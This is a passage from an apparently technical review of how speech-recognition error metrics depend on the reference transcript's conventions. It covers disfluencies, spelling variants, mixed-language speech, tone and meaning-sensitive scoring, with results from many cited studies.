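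EID also depends on the output style the customer chooses. If a benchmark enforced the verbatim reference instead, Rev v2 in intended style would have an EID of 12.80 points for non-fluent aphasia and 3.68 for speakers without aphasia. The penalty arises whenever the output style and the reference don't match, in either direction, and is larger for people with more disfluent speech. This supports the complaint about relying on a single reference, but it doesn't show that intended references are the unfair ones.

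Choi and colleagues also report that enforcing the intended reference widens the error-rate gap between speakers with non-fluent aphasia and those without aphasia from 13.50 to 21.68 points. But the error rate for speakers without aphasia more than doubled, so the ratio between the groups fell from about 4.3 to 3.5. Comparing the groups by ratio would therefore make the intended reference look fairer. With only 12 speakers in the non-fluent group and no margins of error, small differences here don't mean much.

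I would therefore not use EID as a measure of fairness.

It is still useful for the narrower purpose of finding out how much of a group's error rate comes from the scoring rule and how much from the recogniser.

### The same effect in podcasts, meetings and dictation

The choice of reference also changes scores for speakers without any impairment. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) compared verbatim and intended transcripts of the same audio that differed only in disfluencies and similar stylistic details. The two versions differed by 3.7% on TED talks and 12.1% on recorded meetings, so a flawless verbatim recogniser would have a word error rate of 12.1% on the meetings if scored against the intended transcript. The gap between the top models on the Open ASR Leaderboard is far smaller than that.

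Whisper's WER on the TED talks was 5.7% or 7.3%, depending on the reference, but it missed the same 3.8% of content words both times. Wagner and colleagues call this 3.8% the content loss rate and treat the rest of the WER as a difference in style. On the meetings, they attributed about 60% of the WER to style. That is probably too high, because their method would also count any sentence Whisper invented as a difference in style.

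In *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (2024), McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues at Rev had already tried scoring against two references at once. They used 16 hours of podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls, each with a verbatim and an intended transcript. Their program aligns the two transcripts into a network of acceptable wordings that forks wherever the transcribers differed. At each fork, the scorer follows whichever branch gives fewer errors.

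On the podcasts, OpenAI's recogniser had a word error rate of 11.21% against the verbatim transcript, 9.62% against the intended one and 5.45% against the two combined. On the passages where both transcribers had written the same thing, the rate was 4.43%. Using software rules to remove fillers, stutters, repetitions and phrases such as "you know" from both the verbatim reference and the system transcript only lowered the rate from 11.21% to 9.23%. The rules missed, for example, longer repeated phrases and passages where people talked over each other.

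Combining references also changed the ranking. On the earnings calls, Rev's recogniser had a lower word error rate than OpenAI's against the verbatim transcript (7.74% to 13.11%) and against the intended one (5.37% to 6.41%), with its output style matched to the transcript each time. Against both transcripts combined, OpenAI's had the lower rate (4.50% to 5.29%). Rev's researchers have little reason to invent a result that favours a competitor, so this one is fairly convincing.

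Commercial services tested in October and early November 2026 show a similar pattern. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, had one person read messages aloud and scored the services' transcripts against both the script and a corrected record of what the reader said. In a quiet room, Google's Gemini made fewer errors against the script with its clean-up setting on (3.9%) than with it off (6.9%). Against the record of what the reader said, the setting did not help (4.6% on, 3.7% off, a difference that could be chance).

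### Whose grammar the transcript keeps

For some dialects, the transcription convention also decides whether the transcript keeps the speaker's grammar. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compares six transcripts of about ten hours of interviews from CORAAL, a collection of African American speech. Two came from recognisers and four from people: the linguists who built the collection, two sets of Rev transcribers and a second company, Amberscript. Although the companies were told to transcribe verbatim, any two of the human versions differed by 10% to 20% WER. A recogniser's score could change by about five points depending on which human version served as the reference.

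Fillers, false starts and repetitions accounted for the largest share of the differences that Heuser and colleagues could classify, followed by grammar. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", so a transcriber who writes "she is happy" has changed what the speaker said. Rev's style guide told transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", but these two requirements can conflict for this dialect.

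These differences affect which errors an evaluation can detect. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, ran five recognisers on 10,036 utterances from the same collection. An utterance's error rate rose more when the speaker left out "is" or "are" than when the speaker dropped a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test". If a speaker says "she happy" and the recogniser writes "she is happy", that counts as an error against the linguists' transcript, but not against a reference whose transcriber added the "is".

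Transcription style makes scores for African American English less certain, but there is no good evidence that it accounts for the racial gap. Choi and colleagues cite the study by Heuser and colleagues as showing that style, rather than the recogniser's handling of sound, drives the measured disparities for speakers of this dialect. The study can't show that, because it included no other group of speakers for comparison. Mojarad and Tang also point to a 2020 audit in which Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that the gap was just as large on identical phrases and traced it mainly to how the systems handled sound.

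### Rankings on stuttered speech

A buyer may care less about a system's exact score than about which system comes first. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) tested whether the choice of reference changes the ranking. They ran 11 openly available models, with default settings, on 3,430 clips from interviews with people who stutter, and scored each model against a verbatim and an intended reference. The table shows the six models that did best against the intended reference.

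| Model | Type | Intended WER (rank) | Verbatim WER (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary | Encoder-decoder | 13.85% (1) | 21.95% (2) |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 16.13% (2) | 25.01% (3) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | Transducer | 23.84% (3) | 28.30% (6) |
| NVIDIA Fast Conformer | CTC | 25.60% (4) | 25.49% (4) |
| NVIDIA CTC | CTC | 27.43% (5) | 17.20% (1) |
| NVIDIA QuartzNet | CTC | 30.75% (6) | 28.10% (5) |

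NVIDIA CTC came first on verbatim transcription but fifth on intended transcription, where it made about twice as many errors as Canary. The five models missing from the table moved by at most one place between the two rankings, so the choice of reference mattered most among the better models, which are the ones a clinic or an app developer would choose between.

Toyin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models work. An encoder-decoder model relies partly on the text so far, and fluent sentences are more common than fragments in its training data, so it tends to remove fragments. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model labels each moment of sound more or less independently of the text so far, so it is more likely to keep a half-spoken word. A transducer also uses the text so far, but it uses only the sound up to the current moment.

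Either type of model can fail badly on a hard clip. One person said "i had the th the th th therapy", and the intended reference was "i had therapy". Canary produced "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat", and NVIDIA CTC's output ended with "they they a rapi".

The best evidence for this explanation is that the NVIDIA models differ in this way despite being trained on mostly the same data. But three models are exceptions. Fast Conformer, a CTC model, did equally well on both references. Wav2Vec2, also a CTC model, had a slightly lower error rate on the intended reference (34.26% against 34.75%). SpeechBrain's encoder-decoder model did better on the verbatim reference, though its error rates were above 60% on both.

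An experiment by Wagner and colleagues suggests that training data matters at least as much as architecture. They added a few special markers to Whisper that indicate which transcription style to produce, and trained only those markers, leaving the rest of the model frozen. On German recordings, Whisper's F1 score for detecting disfluencies, which combines how many it finds with how many of its detections are right, rose from 10% to 79%, even though the verbatim training examples were all in English. So an encoder-decoder model can produce verbatim transcripts, and Whisper's tendency to clean up speech probably comes largely from the mixture of styles in its training transcripts. Architecture may influence a model's default style, but a buyer who needs verbatim text should test for it rather than choose by architecture.

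### Is a single reference an injustice?

Choi and colleagues argue that relying on one reference is wrong as well as inaccurate. They build on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. One form is hermeneutical injustice. It happens when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience, or to explain it to others, because society has excluded their group from shaping those concepts. Fricker's main example is sexual harassment before the 1970s, when women had no common term for what was happening to them. Applied to speech recognition, the argument runs roughly like this:

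1. Transcribers make reference transcripts by following a convention. Nobody finds the correct text ready-made in the audio.
2. Several conventions are legitimate, and they produce different transcripts of the same speech.
3. Standard benchmarks enforce one convention and treat the result as the truth.
4. That convention fits some speakers worse than others, and the speakers it fits badly had little say in it.
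5. Conventions that would fit them better already exist, but evaluators don't use them.
6. Benchmarks therefore lack the means to recognise these people's speech as legitimate, which is a hermeneutical injustice.

Professional transcribers differ so much on the same interviews that it is hard to dispute that transcripts depend on conventions and that several conventions are legitimate. The claim about benchmarks is only partly right. Most do report a WER without naming the convention, but their references don't all follow the clean standard that the EID figures assume. Wagner and colleagues found that the TED talks reference keeps repetitions and omits fillers, while the meetings reference is close to fully verbatim.

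The weakest claim is that intended references fit people with aphasia badly. Choi and colleagues treat clinical verbatim conventions as the best representation of these speakers, but clinicians and researchers wrote those conventions. Choi and colleagues concede in a footnote that officially recognised conventions often come from people who study a community rather than from its members. The people with aphasia in the Boston group chose the most condensed text. Scoring against an intended reference penalises a recogniser for keeping a speaker's repetitions, which is appropriate if the speaker wants them removed.

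A bad benchmark score is also only indirectly connected to the kind of harm Fricker describes. A person with aphasia does not understand their own experience any less because a recogniser scored 30% on their speech. The harm would have to come through somebody's decision, such as a hospital buying a worse system because of a misleading score. Choi and colleagues could reply that they also mean groups that already have the right concepts but can't get outsiders to adopt them, which some philosophers count as hermeneutical injustice too. The philosopher Kristie Dotson's concept of contributory injustice may fit better. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) defines it as dismissing marginalised people's interpretations, or forcing them through dominant frameworks, so that nobody takes up what they know. A benchmark would fit this definition if its designers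 knew how a community wanted its speech written down and ignored it.

The main practical recommendation doesn't depend on any of this. Choi and colleagues suggest writing "WER = 15% (non-verbatim)" instead of "WER = 15%", which takes almost no effort.

### Which references to accept, and who pays

Anyone who scores against several references has to decide which ones to accept. Choi and colleagues accept a transcription convention if professional guidelines or standards recognise it, if it serves an identifiable purpose, and if nobody designed it to make a particular system look good or bad. Requiring official recognition excludes conventions that a community has worked out for itself but no institution has adopted. They say a fully just evaluation would include such conventions, but their definition doesn't yet allow it.

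Adding an accepted reference can widen a WER-Range but never narrow it, and it can raise an EID but never lower it. WER-Ranges from evaluations that accept different sets of conventions therefore aren't directly comparable.

Cost is the most common practical objection. McNamara and colleagues estimate that two references cost about twice as much as one, and expect that to put people off. Choi and colleagues reply that evaluators pay once and can reuse the transcripts for every later system. They suggest writing several transcripts for 10–20% of the recordings first, and paying for the rest only if the scores differ much between conventions. They also suggest using rules to derive the other versions from one verbatim transcript. The podcast results are a reason for caution about this, since rule-based cleaning left the score far above the score from the combined human references.

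Software can reduce the transcription work in other ways. Mansoor and colleagues used a program that proposed a correction to the script wherever several recognisers had detected the same departure from it, and one listener accepted or rejected each proposal. Because this could favour the recognisers that supplied the proposals, the team rebuilt the reference eleven times, leaving out one recogniser's contribution each time. No recogniser's error rate rose by more than 0.3 points. Under a stricter rule for proposals, the largest rise was 1.2 points, which is enough to change the ranking of recognisers with similar error rates.

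An older method needs only one transcript, with the disfluent words marked. *End-to-End Speech Recognition and Disfluency Removal* (2020) scores the fluent words in the usual way and separately counts how often the system fails to leave out a disfluent word. This works for systems meant to produce intended text, but it would not help a therapist, who wants the disfluent words kept.

The remaining risk is that evaluators will pick whichever reference gives a system the better score. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) describes a competition that openly did something similar for every entrant, scoring each utterance against one reference with disfluencies and one without, and keeping the lower error rate. This is fair between entrants, who may have aimed for either style. But a system that kept a person's repetitions in every other sentence and removed the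 rest could get a perfect score, and its transcripts would suit neither a therapist nor someone dictating an email.

Real systems are inconsistent in this way. When Wagner and colleagues had Whisper generate ten candidate transcripts for each disfluent clip from the meetings, the two most different candidates typically differed by about 15% of their characters. On clean audiobook recordings, the typical difference was zero. McNamara and colleagues combined references passage by passage, which allows even more inconsistency because a system can switch style within a sentence without penalty. They also warn that this can hide human mistakes, since a recogniser that mishears something the same way as one of the transcribers is marked correct.

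Evaluators can avoid most of this by choosing the main reference before they run any system, based on how people will use the text. They can still publish labelled scores against the other references for readers with a different use in mind.

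## Scoring speech that has no single accepted spelling

After an evaluator decides whether the reference transcript keeps repetitions and fillers, someone has to choose how to spell the words. WER compares words as strings of letters, so it counts a full error when the recogniser and the transcriber spell the same word differently.

Spelling variation rarely matters when scoring standard English, because dictionaries settle most spellings. It matters much more for languages that people mostly speak, and for varieties that grew out of contact between languages, such as Aboriginal English, which often have no agreed spelling. In languages that build long words, one wrong letter in a suffix makes the whole word wrong, and each wrong word raises the error rate more because sentences have few words. People who mix languages also use words whose spelling can differ between those languages.

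K, James and colleagues (2025), in *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, collected pairs of sentences in 12 languages that native speakers accepted as valid ways to write the same spoken sentence. Scoring one version of each pair against the other gave a WER of between 40% and 200%. The Sanskrit pair scored 200% because one version writes as two words what the other writes as one, which counts as a substitution and an insertion against a single reference word. K and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate the problem, and some of the English differences are only in punctuation and capitals, so the pairs don't show how common the problem is.

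In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output in 22 Indian languages, then compared the corrected text with the original human transcripts of the same recordings. The two versions differed by 20.4% WER on average. Some of the difference comes from transcribers' mistakes and unclear audio, but a recogniser that matched one version perfectly would still score about 20% against the other.

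### Gadigal, Nyungar and Kukatja

Gadigal and Cadigal are two spellings for the same people and Country in the Sydney region. The traditional owners of the south-west of Western Australia write their name as Nyungar, Noongar or Nyoongar, depending on preference. Hutchinson and colleagues regard this variation as Indigenous people's prerogative, not a weakness to fix. Despite their similar names, Kukatja and Kukatj are unrelated languages whose ancestral lands are thousands of kilometres apart.

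| Reference | System transcript | Word errors | Character errors | For a reader who knows the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadigal | Cadigal | 1 of 1 | 1 of 7 (14.3%) | Same people |
| Nyungar | Noongar | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 (28.6%) | Same people |
| Kukatja | Kukatj | 1 of 1 | 1 of 7 (14.3%) | Different language |

Writing "Cadigal" for "Gadigal" in "she lives on Gadigal land" gives a WER of 20% and a CER of 4%, although a reader who accepts both spellings would find no error. WER treats all three pairs in the table as equally wrong. CER is more lenient, but it gives the one real mistake the same error rate as "Cadigal" and half the error rate of "Noongar".

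### Partial credit for near misses

The main argument for CER is that it needs no word boundaries, word lists or knowledge of the language. CER was about 10% or lower in most of the 12 sentence pairs, though it reached 40% for an Arabic pair. K and colleagues also tested CER against human judgement. They ran four recognisers on 50 read-aloud sentences in each of English, Malayalam and Arabic, and 20 people per language rated the transcripts. The researchers then ranked the four transcripts of each sentence by rating, by WER and by CER.

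| Language | Agreement of WER with human ranking | Agreement of CER with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Malayalam | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.41 | 0.46 |

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. CER did better in all three languages, but only by about five points, and neither metric closely matched the human ranking in Malayalam or Arabic. Native speakers had checked the sentences for grammar beforehand, so the test provides little evidence about speech whose spelling people dispute. The raters also had no particular use for the transcripts in mind. Bhogale and colleagues object that a single wrong character can force someone to retype the whole word on an Indian-language keyboard, in which case CER understates the work needed to correct a transcript.

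Both metrics can give misleading scores if the cleaning code damages the text before scoring. Whisper's widely copied normaliser replaces certain marks with spaces, and in scripts such as Malayalam's those marks include vowel signs. K and colleagues show that it turns a sentence meaning "It is written on the tin" into the equivalent of "t s r i tt e o n t h n".

*Universal-WER* (Ouzerrout, 2024) keeps words as the unit but gives partial credit. A substitution counts only as much as the two words differ, which can be measured by their character error rate, and splitting or merging a word counts as one small error instead of two large ones. A recogniser wrote the Finnish "oletpa tosiaan lapsellinen" ("you really are childish") as "olet pa tosian lapselinen", which has a WER of 133% but scores 12% under the new rule. Over a whole test, the new rule lowered the error rate from 69.1% to 16.1%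 for Finnish and from 92.2% to 47.1% for Hill Mari, a minority language of Russia.

Ouzerrout did not compare these scores with human ratings, so the lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. The method also fails when a word is both split and misspelled. "Tervetuloa" ("welcome"), written as "tervet tuloa", still scores 134%. When errors are weighted by character error rate, writing "Kukatj" for "Kukatja" would count as only a seventh of an error.

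### Lists of accepted spellings

Alternatively, scoring can be lenient only about particular words. Speakers agree on a list that groups accepted spellings, like the one the Aboriginal English project plans, and the scoring program does not count a substitution within a group as an error. If Gadigal and Cadigal are in one group, the three spellings of Nyungar are in another, and Kukatja and Kukatj are in separate groups, the errors in the table above become 0, 0 and 1.

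Character error rate (CER) and partial credit can hide real errors because they are lenient towards anything that looks similar. A list of accepted spellings is lenient only where somebody has said that two spellings are the same word. But one bad entry will hide the same error every time it occurs, so evaluators should publish the list and report strict WER alongside lenient WER. Some entries may also need to work in one direction only. A speaker who deliberately writes "Blak" might not accept "Black" in its place, even if they would accept "Blak" for "Black".

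An early version for Hindi came from Shah, Chadha and colleagues (2022), in *Is Word Error Rate a good evaluation metric for Speech Recognition*. Their program writes out every accepted version of the reference, scores the system transcript against each and keeps the lowest:

Alternate WER = min(WER₁, WER₂, …, WERₙ)

The Hindi word for "beautiful" has two common spellings, सुन्दर and सुंदर. Shah and colleagues use a scoring rule that accepts either one. In their five-word example sentence, "that flower is very beautiful", the other spelling would give an error rate of 20% under WER and zero under their rule. The effect on whole test sets was small. The error rate fell by less than one percentage point in five of six comparisons and by 4.4 points in the sixth. Shah and colleagues found their spelling pairs among their own recogniser's most frequent substitutions, which could favour that recogniser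 over others.

Bhogale and colleagues went much further by replacing each word or short phrase in the reference with a set of accepted forms, such as [passbook, pass book] or [coloured, colored]. Their orthographically-informed WER (OIWER) is the smallest number of edits between the system transcript and any sequence of accepted forms, divided by the length of the reference. The sets cover loanwords, vowel signs, joined and split compounds, regional pronunciations and numbers. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the variants for about 40,000 utterances, and 61 native-speaking transcribers corrected them.

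The best model's average error rate fell by 6.3 points. Averaged over all the models, the error rate fell by about 14 points in Malayalam and Tamil and about 5 in Gujarati and Marathi, whose spelling is more standardised. The gap between Gemini and the best model shrank from 18.1 points to 11.5, and from 17.4 to 4.3 in Tamil. So a good part of what looked like worse recognition was different spelling.

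Bhogale and colleagues also compared OIWER with a "perceived" error rate, which counts only what transcribers changed when they corrected the output. OIWER was still 6.9 points higher on average, and they think ambiguous audio explains most of the gap. The perceived rate may be too low, since people correcting a machine's text can easily leave a plausible mistake alone.

Another remedy, which researchers proposed for dialectal Arabic in 2015, is to collect several complete transcripts of each utterance from different people, score the system against each one and keep the lowest WER. This allows for disagreement about what the speaker said as well as how to spell it. But a sentence with five words that each have two spellings has 2⁵ = 32 valid versions, which is too many to collect in practice. A list of the accepted spellings of each word covers them all with ten entries. Correcting a machine-drafted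 list took the Indian transcribers 1.2 minutes per utterance, compared with 2.4 minutes for writing a new transcript.

Bhogale and colleagues suggest that the machine's lists could replace the corrected ones, because the scores from the two agreed closely (R² = 0.89). That is reasonable for ranking recognisers in a language with plenty of written text. But the machine's lists are a poor way to find rare pairs like Kukatja and Kukatj, and missing such a pair would hardly change the overall agreement. Even the corrected lists relied on fewer than three transcribers per language, which may be too few, since the five Langa residents who compared isiXhosa spellings disagreed on most examples.

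Newer Indian benchmarks use OIWER, and their results show that it doesn't make poor systems look good. In *Voice of India* (2026), most models had error rates above 20%, and the best model had an error rate of 24.8% on Maithili. *Vimarsha* (2026) reports that the best systems' error rates rose from roughly 10–15% to 27–34% on in-the-wild recordings.

### One language in two scripts

Recognisers sometimes write Hindi or Bengali words in Latin letters when the reference uses the native script. Similar mismatches occur when people mix languages. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* (2026) gives a Persian example in which a correct transcript had a WER of 30.8% only because it wrote some words in a different script from the reference.

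Pattnayak (2026), in *SN-WER*, converts both transcripts to one script before scoring:

SN-WER = WER(T(reference), T(system transcript))

T converts letters using a fixed set of rules. On one set of recordings, applying T lowered Whisper's average error rate across five Indian languages from 70% to 64%. For Odia, the rate fell only from 113% to 102%, so most of the errors there were real recognition errors.

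Pattnayak also tested whether SN-WER hides mistakes, and other proposals for lenient scoring would benefit from the same test. Replacing 20–30% of the words with wrong ones raised WER by 10.9 points and SN-WER by 11.9, so SN-WER still counted the errors. Putting up to half the words into Latin letters raised WER by 23.4 points and SN-WER by 15.8, which means SN-WER removed only about a third of the inflation. Pattnayak gives the reduction as 67%, but that is the share that remained. CER rose even more than WER in the Latin-letter test, because almost every letter of a converted word counts as wrong.

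SN-WER suits uses such as search, where the script doesn't matter. People reading captions or learning to read need the right script, so Pattnayak recommends also reporting the ordinary error rates for those uses.

### Mixed languages and lost words

Researchers who study code-switching (moving between languages in one conversation) often use a mixed error rate. The version in *Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali–English podcasts, counts words for English and characters for Nepali:

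MER = (English word errors + Nepali character errors) / (English words + Nepali characters)

Mixed error rate (MER) counts English in words and Nepali in characters, so one wrong suffix doesn't make a long Nepali word entirely wrong. But it gives one English word the same weight as one Nepali character. If a sentence has five English words and five Nepali words of six characters each, a system that gets all the Nepali right and every English word wrong has an MER of 5/35, or 14.3%.

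Ugan, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *PIER*, instead score only the words that matter for the question, usually those from the language the speaker uses less:

PIER = errors on the chosen words / number of chosen words

In the German sentence "das mit den bots glaub ich nicht" ("I don't believe that thing with the bots"), a system that misses only "bots" has a WER of 14% and a PIER of 100%. Ugan and colleagues trained Whisper further on recordings that each contained a single language, then tested it on conversations that mixed Spanish and English. WER improved from 29.4% to 27.9%, but PIER, measured only on the utterances that mixed languages, worsened from 36.4% to 50.8%. A developer who looked only at WER would have chosen the version that was worse at the English words. On Arabic–English speech, however, both scores improved, WER by far more.

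Okocha and Grant (2026), in another paper titled *Beyond Word Error Rate*, found an even larger imbalance in English–Yoruba speech. The system with the best WER, 66.1%, got 34.4% of the English words and 99.0% of the Yoruba words wrong. Three of the 11 systems added large amounts of extra text to their transcripts. Among the other eight, the ranking by WER was fairly close to the ranking on English words (a correlation of 0.74) but unrelated to the ranking on Yoruba words (−0.10). The Yoruba correlation is less informative because all eight systems got more than 96% of the Yoruba words wrong, so their scores differed little.

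A system can therefore get a better average score by losing one of a speaker's languages. Members of the New Zealand Chinese community found this problem when they tested Whisper on interviews they were recording with Cantonese-speaking elders to help keep the language alive. For *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026) transcribed nine and a half minutes of one man's interview by hand. Its 1,198 words were in English, te reo Māori, Cantonese and Taishanese, a related Chinese variety. They then compared 16 Whisper set-ups.

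The best set-up had a WER of 12.10%, compared with 17.78% for the next best. Wong and colleagues say it achieved this by sacrificing the non-English passages. At one point the speaker says "go to hell" in Cantonese and then, after "or, you know", in Taishanese, to show how the two differ. The best set-up transcribed this as "Nihusila was, you know, Nihusila". In a longer passage, another version of Whisper transcribed the Taishanese for "eat" as "Help Fan" and for "thank you" as "or Dear".

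None of the set-ups could tell the two varieties apart, so the winner probably scored best because it transcribed the English better. The reference transcript used Chinese characters, which are identical for both versions of "go to hell", so even a transcript with a perfect score would have lost the contrast the speaker was making.

The study covers only one speaker. Whisper was still useful, transcribing nearly 13 hours of interviews in five hours, a job that Wong and colleagues estimate would have taken 508 hours by hand. They recommend using its output as a first draft and spending the time saved on the non-English parts. An error rate for each language would have been more useful for that purpose than the single figure of 12.10%.

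### When pitch distinguishes words

In Yoruba, "ọkọ" means husband, "ọkọ́" means hoe and "ọkọ̀" means vehicle. The accents show pitch, and a wrong one can change the word. WER counts a wrong tone as a wrong word but doesn't show that tone was the cause, and CER combines tone errors with all other character errors. Even so, *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a literature review, found that WER is still the main metric in the field.

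Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, score tone separately. They convert both transcripts into sounds and describe each sound by 24 features, such as whether it is nasal or has a high tone. After aligning the two sequences, they compare the features of each pair:

Cost of a pair = features that differ / features that apply to either sound

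Feature error rate (FER) = total cost / number of sounds in the reference

Tone error rate (TER) is the same calculation using only the tone features. The table gives the best model's results on Yoruba and on Uneme, an endangered Nigerian language that was not in the model's original training data.

| Language | WER | CER | FER | TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 78.8% | 30.5% | 15.1% | 37.2% |
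| Uneme | 99.7% | 46.1% | 26.7% | 40.2% |

The Yoruba model got most features of the sounds right but more than a third of the tones wrong, so developers know to work on tone next. Almost every word in the Uneme recogniser's transcripts is wrong, so it would be a mistake to tell Uneme speakers that it is 73% accurate because its FER is 26.7%.

The method also needs a writing system that matches pronunciation closely and marks tone consistently. Yoruba text online often lacks tone marks. Chen and colleagues treat an unmarked Yoruba vowel as mid tone, so if the reference had no marks, correctly recognised high and low tones would be scored as errors.

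Tone may not be the first problem to fix. When Okocha and Grant removed the tone marks and the dots under letters from both transcripts, the WER of most of the better systems changed by less than half a point, because those systems had written hardly any correct Yoruba. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, recommend separate error rates for clicks as well in languages such as isiXhosa and Zulu, where losing a click can change the word.

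### Scottish callers and a misleading baseline

Spelling differences can also make an improved system look worse. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects*, Torgbi, Clayman and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Whisper on 47 hours of calls to an advice charity in north-east Scotland and another on 46 hours of calls to a housing association in the south-east. On new calls to the same organisations, WER fell from 33.6% to 24.0% for the first copy and from 22.2% to 17.3% for the second. Both copies did slightly worse than the original (3.98% and 3.97%, against 3.64%) on a public set of sentences read aloud by people from across the British Isles.

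Torgbi and colleagues then read a random sample of the errors. Many were harmless, such as "southeastern" for "south eastern" or "whiskey" for "whisky". Others arose where the model transcribed a slip verbatim, as in "trough sorry trough", and the reference had only the intended text. The gap closed once the team adjusted the scoring for spacing, dates and American spellings. The retrained models also got some local words right that the original Whisper had missed, including the place name Cambuslang, which it had written as "canvas lying".

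But the retrained models also made new mistakes. One wrote "neutrally assured destruction", and another turned "snowing" into "now ending". The manual reading therefore supports the view that the retrained models were no worse overall on this set, though some of their extra errors were real mistakes and not matters of style. Torgbi and colleagues don't say how many errors were of each kind. They also chose their adjustments after seeing where their own models had lost marks, which makes the result less convincing than if they had fixed the rules beforehand.

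### Languages with nothing to score

A speech recognition service may not offer Wolof, Igbo or Haitian Creole. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues point out that WER can't measure this because there is no output to evaluate. Evaluators usually leave a blank in the table and average the remaining scores. In the Indian comparison, for example, one commercial service covered only 10 of the 22 languages.

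Suppose a service supports three of a city's four main languages and has a WER of 10% in each. Its reported average is 10%. Counting the fourth language as a blank transcript, with a WER of 100%, would raise the average to 32.5%. Neither average is very informative, and reporting the number of languages covered and the error rate for each would be clearer. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues also propose a refusal rate, which would identify services that list a language but often decline to transcribe it. Listing "English" doesn't guarantee support for Jamaican Patwa either.

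Some communities may prefer that software not recognise or record certain speech, for privacy or because of cultural rules. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat this as a legitimate choice. A coverage table should therefore mark languages whose speakers have declined recognition separately from those that developers have not yet supported.

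## Detecting errors that change the meaning

Lists of accepted spellings stop a scorer from counting harmless differences as errors, but every remaining error still counts the same, including those that reverse what a person said. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, examined the errors CrisperWhisper made on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, nine of whom spoke Punjabi English. About 10% of the transcribed content was wrong. Most of the errors were substitutions, and 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning.

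About a quarter of the substitutions (26.5%) lost the meaning but still made sense and sounded like what the speaker had said. These errors are the hardest to catch. When one man said "I did look at that", CrisperWhisper transcribed this as "I didn't look at that", and someone reading only the transcript would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Harrington and colleagues missed several errors in their first rounds of checking, despite their training in phonetics.

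The 88.5% includes any change of meaning, such as "I don't know that" for "I didn't know that", so it doesn't mean that nearly all substitutions do harm. It also rests on yes-or-no judgements that Harrington and colleagues admit are subjective, and they didn't rate the deletions, which made up 37% of the errors. Still, a reader can't tell from a WER of 10% whether the errors change the meaning. Researchers have tried to include this in the score by having people rate each error, by comparing the meanings of the two transcripts numerically, or by asking a language model.

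### Human severity ratings

Live television subtitles often come from a person who repeats the dialogue to a speech recogniser and tidies it along the way. Either the person's editing or the recogniser can introduce an error. The NER model, which broadcasters in Italy and Switzerland have used, takes its name from the number of words (N), edition errors (E) and recognition errors (R). A human assessor rates each error as minor, standard or serious, and the usual weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1:

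NER score = 100% × (N − E − R) / N

N is the number of words in the subtitles, E and R are the summed weights of the errors, and a higher score is better. The table applies the formula to the patient's sentence, "i do not take the blue tablets", with the ratings a careful assessor would probably give.

| System transcript | WER | Rating | NER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| i do take the blue tablets | 14.3% | Serious | (6 − 1) / 6 = 83.3% |
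| i do not take them blue tablets | 14.3% | Minor | (7 − 0.25) / 7 = 96.4% |
| i don't take blue tablets | 42.9% | No error | 5 / 5 = 100% |

The NER model ranks the dangerous transcript last, unlike WER and CER. But four minor errors lower the score as much as one reversed instruction, and a single serious error in a 1,000-word broadcast lowers it by only 0.1 points. Heavily condensed subtitles can also score 100% if the assessor thinks nothing important is missing, which doesn't suit deaf viewers who want every word.

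Assessors often disagree about how serious an error is, and rating is slow. For the aphasia audit alone, an assessor would have had to read about 26,000 transcripts. Most research has therefore gone into automatic measures.

### Embedding scores

An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes for a word or sentence. Text with a similar meaning tends to get similar numbers. Semantic distance (SemDist) compares one embedding for the whole reference with one for the whole system transcript:

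SemDist = 1 − cos(reference, system transcript)

Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the reference's embedding is (3, 4) and the system transcript's is (4, 3), the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96 and the semantic distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

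BERTScore compares words instead of whole sentences. It matches each word in the system transcript with the most similar word in the reference and averages the similarities to get a precision P. Doing the same from the reference side gives a recall R, and the score combines the two:

BERTScore = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

SeMaScore, which its designers built for speech recognition, also takes the spelling into account. It cuts the two transcripts into matching segments and, in outline, multiplies each segment's similarity by its accuracy:

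SeMaScore = weighted average over segments of [similarity × (1 − error rate)]

Toyin and colleagues scored some of their stuttered clips with all three kinds of measure, using the intended transcript as the reference. A lower score is better for WER, and a higher score is better for the other two.

| Intended reference | System transcript | WER | SeMaScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twenty percent environmental | 20 percent environmental | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
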